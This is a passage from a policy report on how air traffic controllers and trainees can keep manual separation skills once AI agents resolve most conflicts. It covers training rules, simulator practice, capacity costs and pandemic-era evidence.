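| Times a new conflict follows within two minutes of the last | 29 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Mistakes the instructor can correct | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Hours needed to solve 600 conflicts | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |

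American controllers spent an average of four hours per shift at a working position in 2025, according to the FAA's plan. At that rate, the trainee would need 50 shifts without automation. With 90 per cent automation, the trainee would need 500, or two and a half years at 200 shifts a year. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a trainee learns as much from each conflict when solving about one a shift as when solving twelve.

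As the agent takes on more of the work, pairs of conflicts that come close together become rare much faster than conflicts in general. When it takes 90 per cent, the trainee solves a tenth as many conflicts but gets only about a hundredth as many of these pairs, roughly one every 335 hours. The trainee would therefore almost never practise dividing attention between two problems, which is much of the difficulty of a busy sector.

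Automation also makes it harder for instructors to judge a trainee's progress. Training managers on IFATCA's panel said they distinguish slow learners from trainees who will never qualify by watching whether errors decline over months. If a trainee improves from a mistake in every tenth conflict to one in every twentieth, mistakes fall from 30 to 15 per 100 hours without automation, which an instructor would notice. With 90 per cent automation, they fall from three to one or two, which could easily be luck.

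Splitting the work between trainee and agent may be less simple in practice. If the agent controlled a random half of the aircraft, rather than solving half of the conflicts, the trainee would control both aircraft in only a quarter of all conflicts. In half of them, the trainee would control one aircraft and the agent the other. An agent might also hand over only the conflicts it could not easily solve, leaving a beginner to face the hardest cases without having practised on easy ones.

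### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Bainbridge warned that people who learn after automation arrives will lack the skills of the manual operators they replace. During a failure, they could make the same mistakes as experienced controllers who have become rusty, but a refresher course won't be enough for them because they never learned those skills. A rusty controller can recover quickly with practice, as one of the Dutch instructors seemed to.

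In an invented example, a controller who works 200 four-hour shifts a year without automation resolves 2,400 conflicts annually, or 24,000 in ten years. If automation resolved 90 per cent of them, the controller would need 100 years to resolve 24,000.

Some controllers fall in between because they qualify by hand and then go straight to automated work. They have met the standard once but have little experience beyond it. EASA's pandemic guidance says that professionals keep learning after they certify, and that a period of low activity can stop this learning as well as erode existing skills. It also describes trainees who could continue on-the-job training during the pandemic but could not reach the required level because there was too little traffic. An AI agent that solves most of the conflicts could have a similar effect even when traffic is heavy.

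Research on other professions covers both problems. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for early signs of bowel cancer. After they had got used to AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations without it, down from 28.4 per cent. The rate fell by about a fifth among doctors who were already trained, although detection also depends on which patients come in. The article also quotes Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, as saying that AI speeds up senior programmers but can harm younger ones, who learn by working with experts.

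The clearest test of how AI affects learning comes from a study of programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete short tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users were not significantly faster on average.

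People who handed the whole task to the assistant learned little, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it did much better. But they chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The result applies only partly to controllers. Finding an error in AI-written code resembles checking an agent's clearance, so the programmers' weakness on questions about finding errors is worrying. But they already knew how to program, worked for a short time at their own pace and took the quiz straight afterwards. Trainee controllers work under time pressure for months, with an instructor who can insist that they think before they look at the answer. The experiment supports the general worry that people learn less when software does the work for them, but it doesn't show how much less a controller would learn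 over two years.

### Manual qualification first

The most direct remedy is to have every trainee qualify on live traffic with the agent switched off. Trainees would then have demonstrated the full skill to an assessor before starting automated work. A unit could also require a further period of manual work after qualification, since people who have only just reached the standard are likely to lose their skill sooner than experienced controllers.

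Keeping sectors under manual control for training reduces capacity, because a sector without the agent can handle less traffic, but the loss may be acceptable. Suppose a centre trains 20 people a year and each needs 800 hours of live work, about a year of shifts, for a total of 16,000 hours. A sector open for 16 hours a day provides 5,840 hours a year, so the centre would need to keep nearly three sectors under manual control. A centre with 30 sectors could do this with a modest loss of capacity, but a centre with five might not be able to spare that many.

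Training on quieter sectors would reduce the cost. The FAA already sends most new tower and approach trainees to less busy facilities, partly because trainees who start at demanding ones drop out more often. Once certified, they can move to a busier facility and train again there. En route trainees, however, go straight to the centres, which are among the most complex facilities. En route traffic is also what AI agents of the kind now in simulation are meant to handle. Anne Kathrine Jensen of the training company Entry Point North suggested in IFATCA's panel that trainees could qualify on a few sectors and work those before going on to the full set.

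A quiet sector gives trainees few conflicts to handle, which is also the problem with an automated one. A trainee who sees one conflict an hour will learn the radio work and the local procedures but will rarely have to handle two problems at once. Quiet sectors therefore suit the start of training, but the trainee still needs a period of manual control in heavy traffic before working with the agent.

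### Learning to supervise an agent

Controllers need separate on-the-job training in supervising automation. Adrian Flora, the Romanian manager, wrote that most providers don't yet prepare trainees adequately for the shift from separating aircraft to managing systems. He wants courses on working with automation and on recovering when it behaves unexpectedly. Jensen and another training provider, Dirch Jans, said that training still concentrates on tactical control, the minute-by-minute separation of aircraft. These are professional opinions, not test results. A unit that cut tactical practice to make room for supervision training would weaken the skill controllers need when they take over from the automation.

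One way to combine the two is to hide the agent's plan until the trainee has made one. When BAW123 asks to climb, the trainee writes down "stop at 34,000 feet" and only then sees the agent's plan. The instructor compares the two plans and asks about any difference. In the example above, this would give the trainee 300 decisions in 100 hours, however much the agent handled. It would also expose a trainee who approves everything without thinking.

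The trainee would still not see how their own plan worked out, because the aircraft would follow the agent's. A simulator could help. EUROCONTROL's *Safety occurrences during on-the-job training* (2005) suggested giving instructors and trainees access to a simulator during the live phase, so that they could repeat events from real traffic and learn more from them. At an AI-run unit, the recorded-traffic exercises proposed for refresher training would also work here, with the trainee's instructions replacing the agent's. This would be closer to real practice than the written exercises that helped the Bochum students so little, but nobody has tested it.

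Trainees would also need to learn where the agent tends to go wrong. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that a current tool was right 90 per cent of the time, and described learning to be careful in places where it had been wrong before. If an agent makes mistakes much less often, a single trainee may never see the typical ones. A whole watch would see many more, so instructors could collect those cases and go through them with each newcomer.

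### Experienced controllers returning to manual work

A few supervised shifts might be enough for controllers who once worked by hand. They would run the sector with the agent off and an instructor beside them, starting in moderate traffic, until the instructor was satisfied that they could manage busy periods. During the pandemic, EASA expected many controllers to recover their skills through daily work and some short theory lessons, because traffic was coming back slowly. If an agent failed, controllers would have to take over its traffic at once, so they would need these shifts beforehand.

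Under EASA's draft amendments to the licensing rules, a controller who has not used a type of licence for four years needs an assessment of existing competence before starting on-the-job training again. But a controller who spent those four years watching an AI agent solve every conflict would probably still count as using the licence, and so would not need the assessment. A better trigger would be the time since the controller last ran the sector by hand.

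### Instructors who no longer practise

On-the-job training depends on instructors who can control traffic well themselves. In 2021, EASA named the erosion of instructors' competence as a key concern after a long period with little or no on-the-job training. It raised the same concern about assessors, and urged that they keep up their own controlling skills before assessing others. EASA gave no measurements, and it was writing about a temporary shortage of traffic, whereas an AI agent that handled most of the traffic would make the shortage of practice permanent.

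An instructor needs better judgement than a trainee, because the instructor has to know how long it is safe to wait before stepping in. An instructor whose sense of climb rates has faded may interrupt as soon as an aircraft starts to climb, before the trainee has had a chance to spot the conflict, or may on another day wait too long. Skill at teaching can also fade separately from skill at controlling. IFATCA's panellists agreed that an excellent controller can be a poor instructor, and Jans complained that refresher training for instructors is too often done only to meet a requirement.

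The draft European rules require on-the-job instructors to have two years' recent work as a controller, and assessors who qualify people to work a sector to have been qualified on it themselves for at least a year. As with simulator instructors, supervising an agent could count as this experience. But the draft lets instructors count teaching time for no more than half of the hours they need to stay qualified, which implies that watching someone else control is not enough practice. It would be reasonable to be similarly cautious about counting time spent watching an agent.

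Retired controllers could help teach manual control, but only for a while. About 150 of the FAA's 313 facilities use a contractor that employs former controllers as classroom and simulator instructors. These instructors are not allowed to teach on live traffic, because they are not FAA employees and don't have current knowledge of the facility. Their experience of manual work would still be useful in the simulator for some years after an AI agent was introduced, but their eventual replacements would have spent their careers supervising the agent.

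A centre that keeps some sectors manual for its trainees could use them for its instructors too. Instructors would teach there on some shifts and control the traffic alone on others, so that they keep making the decisions they have to correct in trainees. If they spent as many hours controlling as teaching, the centre with 20 trainees would need about 32,000 hours of manual work a year, or between five and six sectors.

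## Minimum hours and planned manual control of live traffic

Fully trained controllers will also need ways to keep practising separating real aircraft themselves once an agent can do it for them. They already have to work a minimum number of hours to stay qualified, but regulators wrote those rules for sectors where the controller on duty makes the decisions. No centre has such an agent yet, so the schedules in this section are proposals and the numbers in the worked examples are invented. The evidence comes from the rules for today's controllers, reactor operators and pilots, one flight-simulation experiment, and design workshops with controllers.

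### The hours controllers work now

Procter and Rouncefield report a minimum of 14 hours a month for the United Kingdom, but they give no source, and it may not be a national rule. The CAA's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2024), the British regulator's licensing guide, confirms that there is a minimum. Each unit's competence scheme sets the number, an arrangement Britain kept from European Union law. Fourteen hours may just be the figure at the units the two researchers observed.

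SKYbrary's *Minimum Hours in Position* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes two requirements that every European scheme must contain. Controllers must work a minimum number of hours within a period of no more than 12 months, and they may not be away from the work for more than 90 days in a row. Those who fail to meet either one must complete the remedy set by their unit, such as simulator sessions, shifts with an instructor or an assessment. Units can also add a quarterly minimum. Without one, a controller who needed 168 hours a year could work nearly all of them in the spring, then one shift every three months, and still meet both requirements.

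Most controllers work far more than this. Someone on 200 four-hour shifts a year works 800 hours, almost five times the British figure. The minimum matters mainly for people who have other duties, such as managers and simulator instructors, and for controllers qualified in several kinds of work. Experience with today's minimums therefore provides little evidence about a centre where everyone is close to the minimum and no colleague nearby does the job every day.

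SKYbrary describes one part-time controller, with details changed to keep him anonymous. He had not controlled full time for almost 15 years and worked a few days a month in operations alongside a project. Three weeks after his previous day in operations, he saw well in advance that two aircraft on nearly opposite tracks would come too close. He turned them, as he had done many times before, but not far enough. They lost separation, and the same thing happened again two months later.

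Three or four days a month, at four hours a day, is 12 to 16 hours, so the controller could have met a minimum like the British one. He noticed the conflict early but still misjudged how big a turn it needed. This could be skill decay, but SKYbrary also warns that people with another main job may be distracted, and he could not explain his mistakes.

### What an hour should count for

European rules count the hours a controller spends "exercising the privileges of the licence", which the CAA explains as providing an air traffic control service. If a supervising controller remained responsible for the traffic, a unit could argue that every hour spent watching the agent counts in full, and controllers could then stay qualified for years without choosing any instructions themselves.

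Regulators could count time spent supervising an AI agent toward at most half of the required hours. A controller with a minimum of 14 hours a month would then have to control traffic by hand for at least seven. Regulators already apply the same limit to the time instructors spend teaching on live traffic, and they don't count simulator teaching at all.

They could also count decisions instead of hours. In the invented sector used earlier for on-the-job training, three conflicts an hour need a decision, so a controller makes 42 decisions in 14 hours of manual work. Suppose the rule required 42 a month. If the agent solved 90 per cent of conflicts, a controller who spent the usual 67 hours a month at the sector would solve only about 20. Working about eight of those hours by hand would bring the total to 42.

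A decision should count only if the controller made it before seeing the agent's plan. Otherwise, a controller could meet the minimum by clicking "accept" 42 times. Even then, a controller who was three conflicts short on the last day of the month might take easy ones from the agent, or take over at an awkward moment. Controllers who plan well also prevent conflicts and so have fewer to solve, which means a strict count would penalise them.

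A mixed rule looks more workable. It would require a minimum number of manual hours above a set level of traffic and limit the gap between manual sessions. The unit would use its record of decisions to check that controllers did real work in those hours. European schemes can already combine yearly and quarterly minimums with a maximum absence, so regulators would mostly need to apply the same limits separately to manual control.

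European rules already treat one fallback skill as its own qualification. The skill is procedural control, which means separating aircraft without radar. According to the guidance in EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, radar controllers don't need the qualification merely to cope with a radar failure. But if a unit's contingency plan is to keep providing a service by procedural control, its controllers should hold and maintain the qualification. By the same logic, a centre that planned to keep traffic moving by hand after its AI agent failed would need controllers with a current qualification in manual control, while one that planned only to clear its airspace safely might manage with less.

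### Reactor operators and pilots

American nuclear power plants have a stricter minimum. According to the summary in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a licensed reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, compared with 42 at the British controllers' figure. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before they resume. A controller who spends four hours of each shift at a position would need ten supervised shifts to do the same.

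Much of a reactor operator's shift is monitoring, so the hours mainly keep the operator familiar with the plant. Other rules cover the rarer skills. Every year, operators must take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. If regulators copied only the shift requirement for an AI-run sector, controllers would know the agent and the traffic well but could be out of practice at separating aircraft.

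The American rule for airline pilots counts actions instead. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This is easy to check, but a pilot can meet the rule and leave everything between take-off and landing to the autopilot. The Boeing 747 pilots described earlier had the most trouble navigating without the computer, a skill the rule does not cover.

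Regulators have tried to fill that gap with advice. In January 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. EASA issued similar advice in April. The reasoning is explained in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* (2014) by McKenney, an airline captain who co-chaired the working group of regulators and industry whose findings led to the FAA's advice. The group concluded that initial and recurrent training could not be the only way to maintain manual flying skills, which it took to include judgement and situational awareness. Airlines also had to give pilots chances to use those skills on normal flights, and their policies had to allow it. The group did not focus on controllers, but McKenney thinks they also need practice outside their annual training.

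Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly tell whether its advice had changed anything.

Advice alone would probably do even less in a control centre. On a busy day, leaving the agent on is the safer choice, and a controller who may practise "when conditions permit" can always find a reason to wait. Gan and Gan's model suggests that managers face a similar temptation. As long as an automated checker is working, improving it reduces what the organisation gains from extra human skill, so managers may cut practice even if they foresee the loss of skill. A mandatory minimum would remove that option, and it would be easy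 to monitor if the centre's software recorded whether the agent or a person gave each instruction.

### Rotation, manual periods and manual sectors

Procter and Rouncefield suggest that rotating between roles and continuing to control by hand may help controllers who would otherwise only supervise. They don't propose a schedule. As an example, suppose a centre has ten sectors with one person at each, and runs two of them without the agent. If everyone takes equal turns, each controller spends a fifth of the year's 800 hours, or 160 hours, at a manual sector. This is just under the 168 hours implied by the British figure.

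If one person could supervise two automated sectors at once, the centre would need six people on duty instead of ten. Two of the six would still be controlling by hand, so each controller's share of manual control would rise to about 267 hours a year. Cutting staff would therefore give the remaining controllers more practice, but four fewer people would be on duty to take over if the agent failed everywhere.

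Controllers can rotate only between sectors they are qualified to work. If the same two sectors are always manual, controllers maintain their local knowledge of those two but gradually lose it for the other eight. The centre could change which sectors are manual every month or so.

Alternatively, it could switch the agent off in every sector at set times, perhaps for two hours on a Tuesday morning and two on a Thursday afternoon. Each sector would then get some manual control, and the staff who limit traffic could reduce the flow beforehand. The takeover would also be orderly. If BAW123 were climbing through AEU666's level when the period was due to start, the agent could finish handling that climb first, then list any other outstanding instructions while the controller watched the traffic for ten minutes. This is much easier than a real failure, but it would give controllers regular practice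 in building a picture of traffic that the agent has arranged.

If the periods are fixed, a controller who is off every Tuesday gets half the practice, and one who always works Tuesdays sees the same flights at the same hour each week. The centre would need to vary the times and assign controllers to them according to how long they had gone without manual work.

Permanently manual sectors are the simplest to run. It is always clear to neighbouring sectors whether a person is in control, nobody has to switch the agent on and off, and trainees and instructors can use the same sectors. The centre would still have to assign its other controllers to shifts there. If it relied on volunteers, controllers who enjoyed manual control would take most of the shifts, and those who had lost confidence in it could avoid them.

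### Automation that hands tasks back

Software could also decide when the controller should do more of the work. This approach, called adaptive automation, takes over tasks when a person is overloaded and returns them when the workload drops. The book chapter *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, because attention also slips when there is too little to do.

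*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people makes them better at monitoring the automation. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants handled tracking and fuel management themselves and had to notice when the automation handling the engine gauges failed. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the comparison groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

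Everyone was poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. When the automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had done the manual work detected significantly more failures than before. This suggests that even a short spell of manual control might reduce a controller's complacency later in the same shift.

The experiment measured how well people monitored automation for the rest of a laboratory session, so it does not show that ten minutes of manual control preserves a manual skill. A controller might have to take over after months of supervision. The naval chapter nevertheless lists Parasuraman and colleagues among studies said to show that adaptive automation improves performance, workload and awareness, and maintains skills. Their result is evidence of better monitoring, and watching gauges is a much simpler task than separating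 aircraft.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how adaptive automation might work at a controller's desk. CODA, a European project's assistant, has three modes. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In the middle mode, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In the strongest mode, it takes the task, tells the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

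CODA chooses the mode from ratings of the traffic, the controller's task load and, if sensors give a reliable reading, the controller's mental state. Each is rated low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for now and for the near future. If the present and the forecast count equally, traffic that is medium now but about to become high scores 2.5. If 2.5 is the threshold for stepping up and the score stays there long enough, CODA starts offering help. Low traffic with a medium forecast scores 1.5. If that is the threshold for stepping down, CODA returns to manual mode after another delay. The gap between the thresholds stops it from switching back and forth. Without a reliable reading of the controller's mental state, CODA cannot enter the strongest mode.

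The CODA assistant may help to change an aircraft's transponder code or prepare a routine handover, but the controller detects and resolves every conflict. The project refined the design in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024, with some students and eight controller instructors who each had more than 15 years' experience. Two of the instructors attended the last workshop, where controllers recommended "moderate use" of the assistant because they worried about losing skills, even though it would take only routine tasks. The workshops collected opinions about a prototype and did not measure anyone's skill.

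Controllers' comments about timing at the same workshop would matter more if software handed separation back to them. They said five seconds was much too short for a veto and preferred 10 or 15. They also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic. An agent returning a whole sector would probably have to give at least that much warning, since BAW123 and AEU666 can fly from 40 miles away to the crossing point in five minutes.

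Handing separation back according to workload would have a more basic flaw, because the controller would work by hand when the sector was quiet and the agent would take over whenever it became busy. If the agent failed at a peak after a few years of this, the controller might have to handle heavy traffic alone for the first time. The second group's results in the 1996 experiment suggest a better trigger. The software could hand work back when a controller's performance or recent practice fell below a set level, at a time when traffic was demanding but manageable.

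### What live practice costs

A manual sector usually has to accept fewer aircraft than an automated one. The table assumes one person at each sector and 67 hours a month at a position. The German Aerospace Center reported the 25 per cent gain from simulation, and the doubling is hypothetical.

| Manual control per controller each month | Share of sector time without the agent | Average capacity lost if the agent allows 25% more traffic | Average capacity lost if it allows twice the traffic |
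|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 12% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 14 hours | 21% | 4% | 10.5% |
| 28 hours | 42% | 8% | 21% |

The average loss in the first two rows looks acceptable, but its effect depends on the time of day. Manual control at three in the morning delays no flights, because the sector has spare capacity. At eight in the morning it does cause delays, and airlines would press for practice to move to the quiet hours.

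Qualified controllers learn much less in quiet hours, just as trainees do in quiet sectors. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, while six form only 15. If conflicts rise in proportion to the number of pairs, a sector that produces three an hour with 12 aircraft produces about 0.7 with six. A controller would then see roughly 70 conflicts in a hundred hours of manual control, instead of 300. A conflict would begin within two minutes of the previous one only once or twice in those hours, compared with 29 times in the busier sector.

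SKYbrary points out that sector limits are based on controllers who do routine tasks quickly, and that traffic a regular controller would handle safely can overload someone who seldom works in operations. Traffic in a manual period might therefore have to start below today's limit and increase over an hour or several shifts. Controllers could practise with the heaviest traffic in the simulator, where overload harms nobody.

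The hardest part of planned manual control to justify is the added risk to aircraft. Suppose one flight in a million loses separation under the agent and five in a million do under manual control. If people handled 12 per cent of flights by hand, the overall rate would rise to about 1.5 in a million, an increase of nearly half. Passengers on those flights would bear a small extra risk so that controllers could protect other passengers during a future failure. Whether this saves lives overall depends on how often the agent fails in difficult traffic and how much better controllers would cope if they had practised, and nobody has figures for either.

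Air traffic control already accepts a version of this trade, because trainees learn on live flights with an instructor ready to step in. An agent could provide a similar safeguard for qualified controllers by running in the background and warning them if, say, two aircraft were two minutes from losing separation. If the warnings came too early, controllers might learn to wait for them, and the agent would not help if it had the same fault that controllers were practising to handle. But with this safeguard and traffic no heavier than today's, manual periods seem unlikely to be less safe than the current system. The objection will become stronger as agents improve, because passengers will compare manual control with the agent rather than with the past.

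### Licences tied to equipment

The number of manual hours a centre needs also depends on what a licence covers. Some organisations want to replace qualification by sector with a "system-based" licence, which would certify controllers on a particular traffic management system wherever it was installed. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) describes this proposal and argues against it.

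IFATCA says supporters hope to relieve staff shortages. The system would supply the geography, procedures and usual traffic patterns, so controllers would have much less to learn for each sector. A centre could then presumably bring in people from elsewhere. A single licence could also make minimum hours easier to meet. SKYbrary notes that a controller who works at three kinds of position gets at best a third of the hours at each. If manual hours at any sector counted towards one licence, a few manual sectors could keep a large workforce current.

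IFATCA replies that such a licence would undervalue what controllers contribute when something unexpected happens. In a failure, they need to know the terrain, the frequencies, the traffic flows and where conflicts tend to occur. Some of this knowledge is tacit and isn't in any database. IFATCA also expects controllers to lose proficiency as AI takes over more of their tasks, so those with such a licence would have neither local knowledge nor recent practice. Two of its committees therefore proposed at its 2025 conference to make a provisional policy against these licences permanent.

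IFATCA lists system failures in support of its position, but it doesn't describe local knowledge keeping aircraft safe or traffic moving in any of them. In August 2024, Romania's Brașov airport, whose tower controllers work remotely, lost its video feed and suspended flights until the next morning. In December 2024, a system failure grounded all flights at Edinburgh. The list also includes the faulty software update that disrupted airlines worldwide in July 2024 and the British flight-planning failure of 2023. The National Research Council's evidence on the importance of local knowledge is better support for IFATCA's position.

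The dispute depends partly on which equipment would keep working if the agent failed. If the maps, procedures and traffic patterns were on separate equipment that stayed available, a visiting controller with recent manual practice might manage an unfamiliar sector in moderate traffic. If they were lost with the agent, the licence would depend on information the controller no longer had.

A centre could also split the qualification. Anyone certified on the system could supervise the agent, as long as someone with current manual experience of that sector was close enough to take over within a minute or two. One such person could cover several sectors if faults were isolated, but every sector would need its own if the agent failed across the whole centre.

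## Can occasional training replace regular live practice?

A centre that has its controllers work by hand for part of each month gives up some capacity and accepts a small extra risk to the flights they handle. Nobody has shown whether a few days a year in the simulator would keep controllers just as good without losing capacity or adding risk. The evidence comes from controllers who worked through the pandemic and from pilots, doctors and students, but none comes from a unit where an AI agent separates the aircraft.

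### The comparison nobody has run

Researchers could settle the question by randomly splitting equally skilled controllers at an AI-run centre into groups. Everyone would supervise the agent on most shifts. One group would also control live traffic by hand for, say, 14 hours a month, while another would practise only in the simulator, for five days a year. After a year or two, each controller would run a busy sector without the agent, and assessors who didn't know which group each controller was in would mark the first attempt.

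Researchers would also want a group that got no manual practice. If those controllers did as well as the others, supervising the agent would be enough to keep the skill without either kind of practice.

The result could depend on how the controllers are tested. A simulator test could favor those who had trained in the simulator, because they would know the equipment and the kinds of problems that scripted exercises tend to include. In a test on live traffic, with an instructor ready to take over, one controller might get an easy hour and another a hard one, so the researchers would need to test many controllers or test each one several times.

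Nobody appears to have run this comparison, even on a small scale with today's controllers, though the search was limited and could have missed a study. The Dutch military experiment by ten Hove and colleagues comes closest, but it followed only five people and assigned none of them to live or simulated practice. One obstacle is that European controllers must normally work live hours to stay qualified, so employers have no group of current controllers who practise only in the simulator.

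Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because the simulator group would practise less often than the live group as well as in a different setting. If it did worse, the cause could be the long gaps between sessions or the artificial traffic. A centre could shorten the gaps by holding a session every fortnight, but the traffic would still be simulated. Most of the indirect evidence is about how often people practise and gives little indication of whether a simulator is good enough.

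### What units did when the traffic disappeared

The pandemic is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it removed most of the traffic within weeks while many controllers kept their jobs. *The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis for Austro Control* (Vink, 2020) reports that by the end of March 2020, movements had fallen from 800 to 30 at Vienna's airport and from 2,500 to 500 at Austria's area control centre.

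Vink, a psychologist at Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider, reviewed more than 30 sources and estimated how long different skills would last without use. Recently learned procedures would fade first, after two weeks to two months or more. Knowledge of complicated agreements between units and of seldom-used procedures, such as stacking arrivals in a holding pattern, would last three to six months or longer. Equipment-handling habits would last six to nine months, and core skills at least a year.

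The figure for core skills applies to people who have used those skills every day for years, which makes it less reassuring. Vink also found few studies of reduced operations in aviation, and so drew mostly on military, medical and laboratory research. The review advised against simulator training at that stage and suggested reconsidering if the slump lasted more than three months.

Other providers turned to simulators early. While live sectors were quiet, EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre rostered licensed controllers and advanced trainees for simulator exercises with heavy traffic, according to its account in ATC Network's *Training & Simulation* (2022), an industry bulletin. Controllers and students took turns playing the pilots so that the centre could run the additional exercises. The centre says it avoided a fall in competence but gives no measurements.

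ATC Network also reports that New Zealand's provider sent desktop simulators to its control towers and had staff at a central location play the pilots. Tower controllers could then practise with more traffic than their own airport had. In Britain, NATS's *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021) describes a programme to rebuild controllers' confidence and refresh their skills. EASA similarly advised units in 2021 to include simulator sessions with heavy traffic in regular shifts.

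Some regulators and providers also let simulator work officially count in place of live work. According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin 2020 Issue 1* (2020), Spanish controllers could count simulator time towards the minimum hours needed to renew a qualification. Some French units could have controllers demonstrate specific skills in a simulator instead of on live traffic during an assessment. These were emergency measures, and nobody had first established that an hour in the simulator was equivalent to an hour at a live sector.

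The Swiss provider required extra simulation, while Luxembourg's planned none for its active controllers and relied on a four-month extension of their qualifications. If both had put their controllers through the same demanding exercise when traffic returned, the results would have given an idea of how much the extra sessions helped, but only a rough one, because the two providers handle very different traffic. Neither seems to have published such a test.

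About 26 controllers got their licences at Maastricht during the pandemic, according to ATC Network. They finished their training with little live traffic and a lot of simulated traffic, which is roughly what a trainee at an AI-run centre might get. Comparing their later work with that of colleagues who qualified in 2018 or 2019 would give direct evidence on whether simulators can replace live practice, but the centre does not appear to have published such a comparison.

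### What happened during the recovery

The most detailed account of how controllers performed also comes from Austria. *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing of Air Traffic Management* (Vink, 2021) surveyed 94 controllers in July 2020, a few months after European traffic had fallen by up to 95 per cent. Forty per cent worried about losing skill, and 66 per cent rated the mental demands of their work as low or very low, but 89 per cent believed they had kept performing well and safely. From July to December, human factors contributed to reported incidents about as often as usual.

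Vink concluded that technical skills had not degraded, partly because of simulator training and briefings, but believed that confidence and concentration had suffered because people were anxious about their jobs. Some incident reports did mention being "rusty", often after staff had returned from long leave.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Nobody tested the controllers' skill, and only 28 per cent of those invited answered the survey. Most controllers can also handle light traffic safely even if they have lost some of their ability to handle heavy traffic. According to Vink's earlier review, core skills take a year or more to fade, so a survey after four months would probably have found little loss whether or not the simulator sessions worked.

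Belgium has published figures that extend into the recovery. The table uses annual data from skeyes, which controls traffic at the country's airports and in its lower airspace. A separation infringement means that two aircraft came closer than the required minimum, and a runway incursion means that someone was on a runway when they should not have been. Some of the counts were calculated from the company's published percentages.

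| Incidents in Belgium | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation infringements | 44 | 10 | 24 | 38 |
| Of these, skeyes was involved in | 35 | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Runway incursions | 26 | 27 | 33 | 42 |
| Of these, skeyes was involved in | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Between 2021 and 2022, infringements involving skeyes rose by a third, from 21 to 28, while traffic rose by 35 per cent, so the number per flight hardly changed. This is better than it looks, because 35 per cent more flights in the same airspace make about 82 per cent more pairs of aircraft that could meet. In 2022 the company recorded no severe incidents and only one major incident, its second-best result ever.

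The following year looks a little worse. skeyes was involved in 115 safety events of all kinds in 2023, up 29 per cent from 89 in 2022. Traffic grew by about 12 per cent, judging from the company's reporting rates. But most of skeyes's events in 2022 had no effect on safety, and changes in what staff report could account for much of the increase.

Switzerland saw a similar late rise. FOCA, the national aviation regulator, reported 7 per cent more separation infringements per 10,000 flights in 2023 than in 2019, and their average severity had increased. This is weak evidence that Switzerland's extra simulator sessions failed to preserve controllers' skills, because rusty controllers should have had most trouble soon after traffic returned, and by 2023 they had been handling much more traffic for a year or longer. New routes, staff shortages or better reporting could explain the rise just as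 well.

Figures from the start of the slump are even less informative. Airservices Australia's *ANS Safety Reporting and Performance* (2020) found that the rate at which aircraft lost separation held steady or fell in the first weeks. In summer 2020, EUROCONTROL recorded the lowest level of collision-avoidance alerts in five years. With so few aircraft flying, both results would be likely even if controllers had lost a good deal of skill.

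Incident records are also a poor way to detect lost skill. Of 34,460 air traffic records in EASA's data for 2019 to 2023, only 2,453, or about 7 per cent, listed human factors as a contributor. The agency warns that the first report of an incident often omits human factors. Even records that include them may not distinguish lack of practice from tiredness.

*Normal is overrated*, from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes an incident early one morning in late summer 2020, five months after most traffic had stopped. Two aircraft crossed inside the five-mile minimum at 37,000 feet over a European capital. Several things had happened at once, and either lack of practice or boredom could have played a part. Concerned about distraction on quiet shifts, CANSO suggested in *Keeping ATCO skill levels optimised* (2020) that controllers might be allowed to read or do puzzles.

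Travel Weekly's *UK air traffic control service reports strong Covid flights rebound* quotes NATS as saying that it met all its safety targets because it had kept critical skills and provided simulation training. Flights had risen by 75 per cent in a year. The claim may be true, but NATS had no comparable group of controllers who went without the training.

### Why the pandemic was an easier test

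During the pandemic, controllers handled fewer flights but still made every decision about them. They watched real climbs, spoke to real crews and found whatever conflicts arose. A supervisor of an AI-run sector would have plenty of traffic but hardly any decisions to make. The recovery can therefore show, at best, that simulator sessions combined with light live practice were enough, and it leaves open whether the sessions alone would have been enough.

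Traffic also came back slowly, whereas controllers would have to take over suddenly if an AI agent failed. The Dutch provider, LVNL, gradually cut its extra refresher training as live traffic increased, and temporarily restricted some operations to limit the risk, according to ATC Network. Another provider in the same bulletin said that its controllers had adjusted naturally because the increase was gradual. EASA advised units to plan for about 10 per cent more traffic than they expected.

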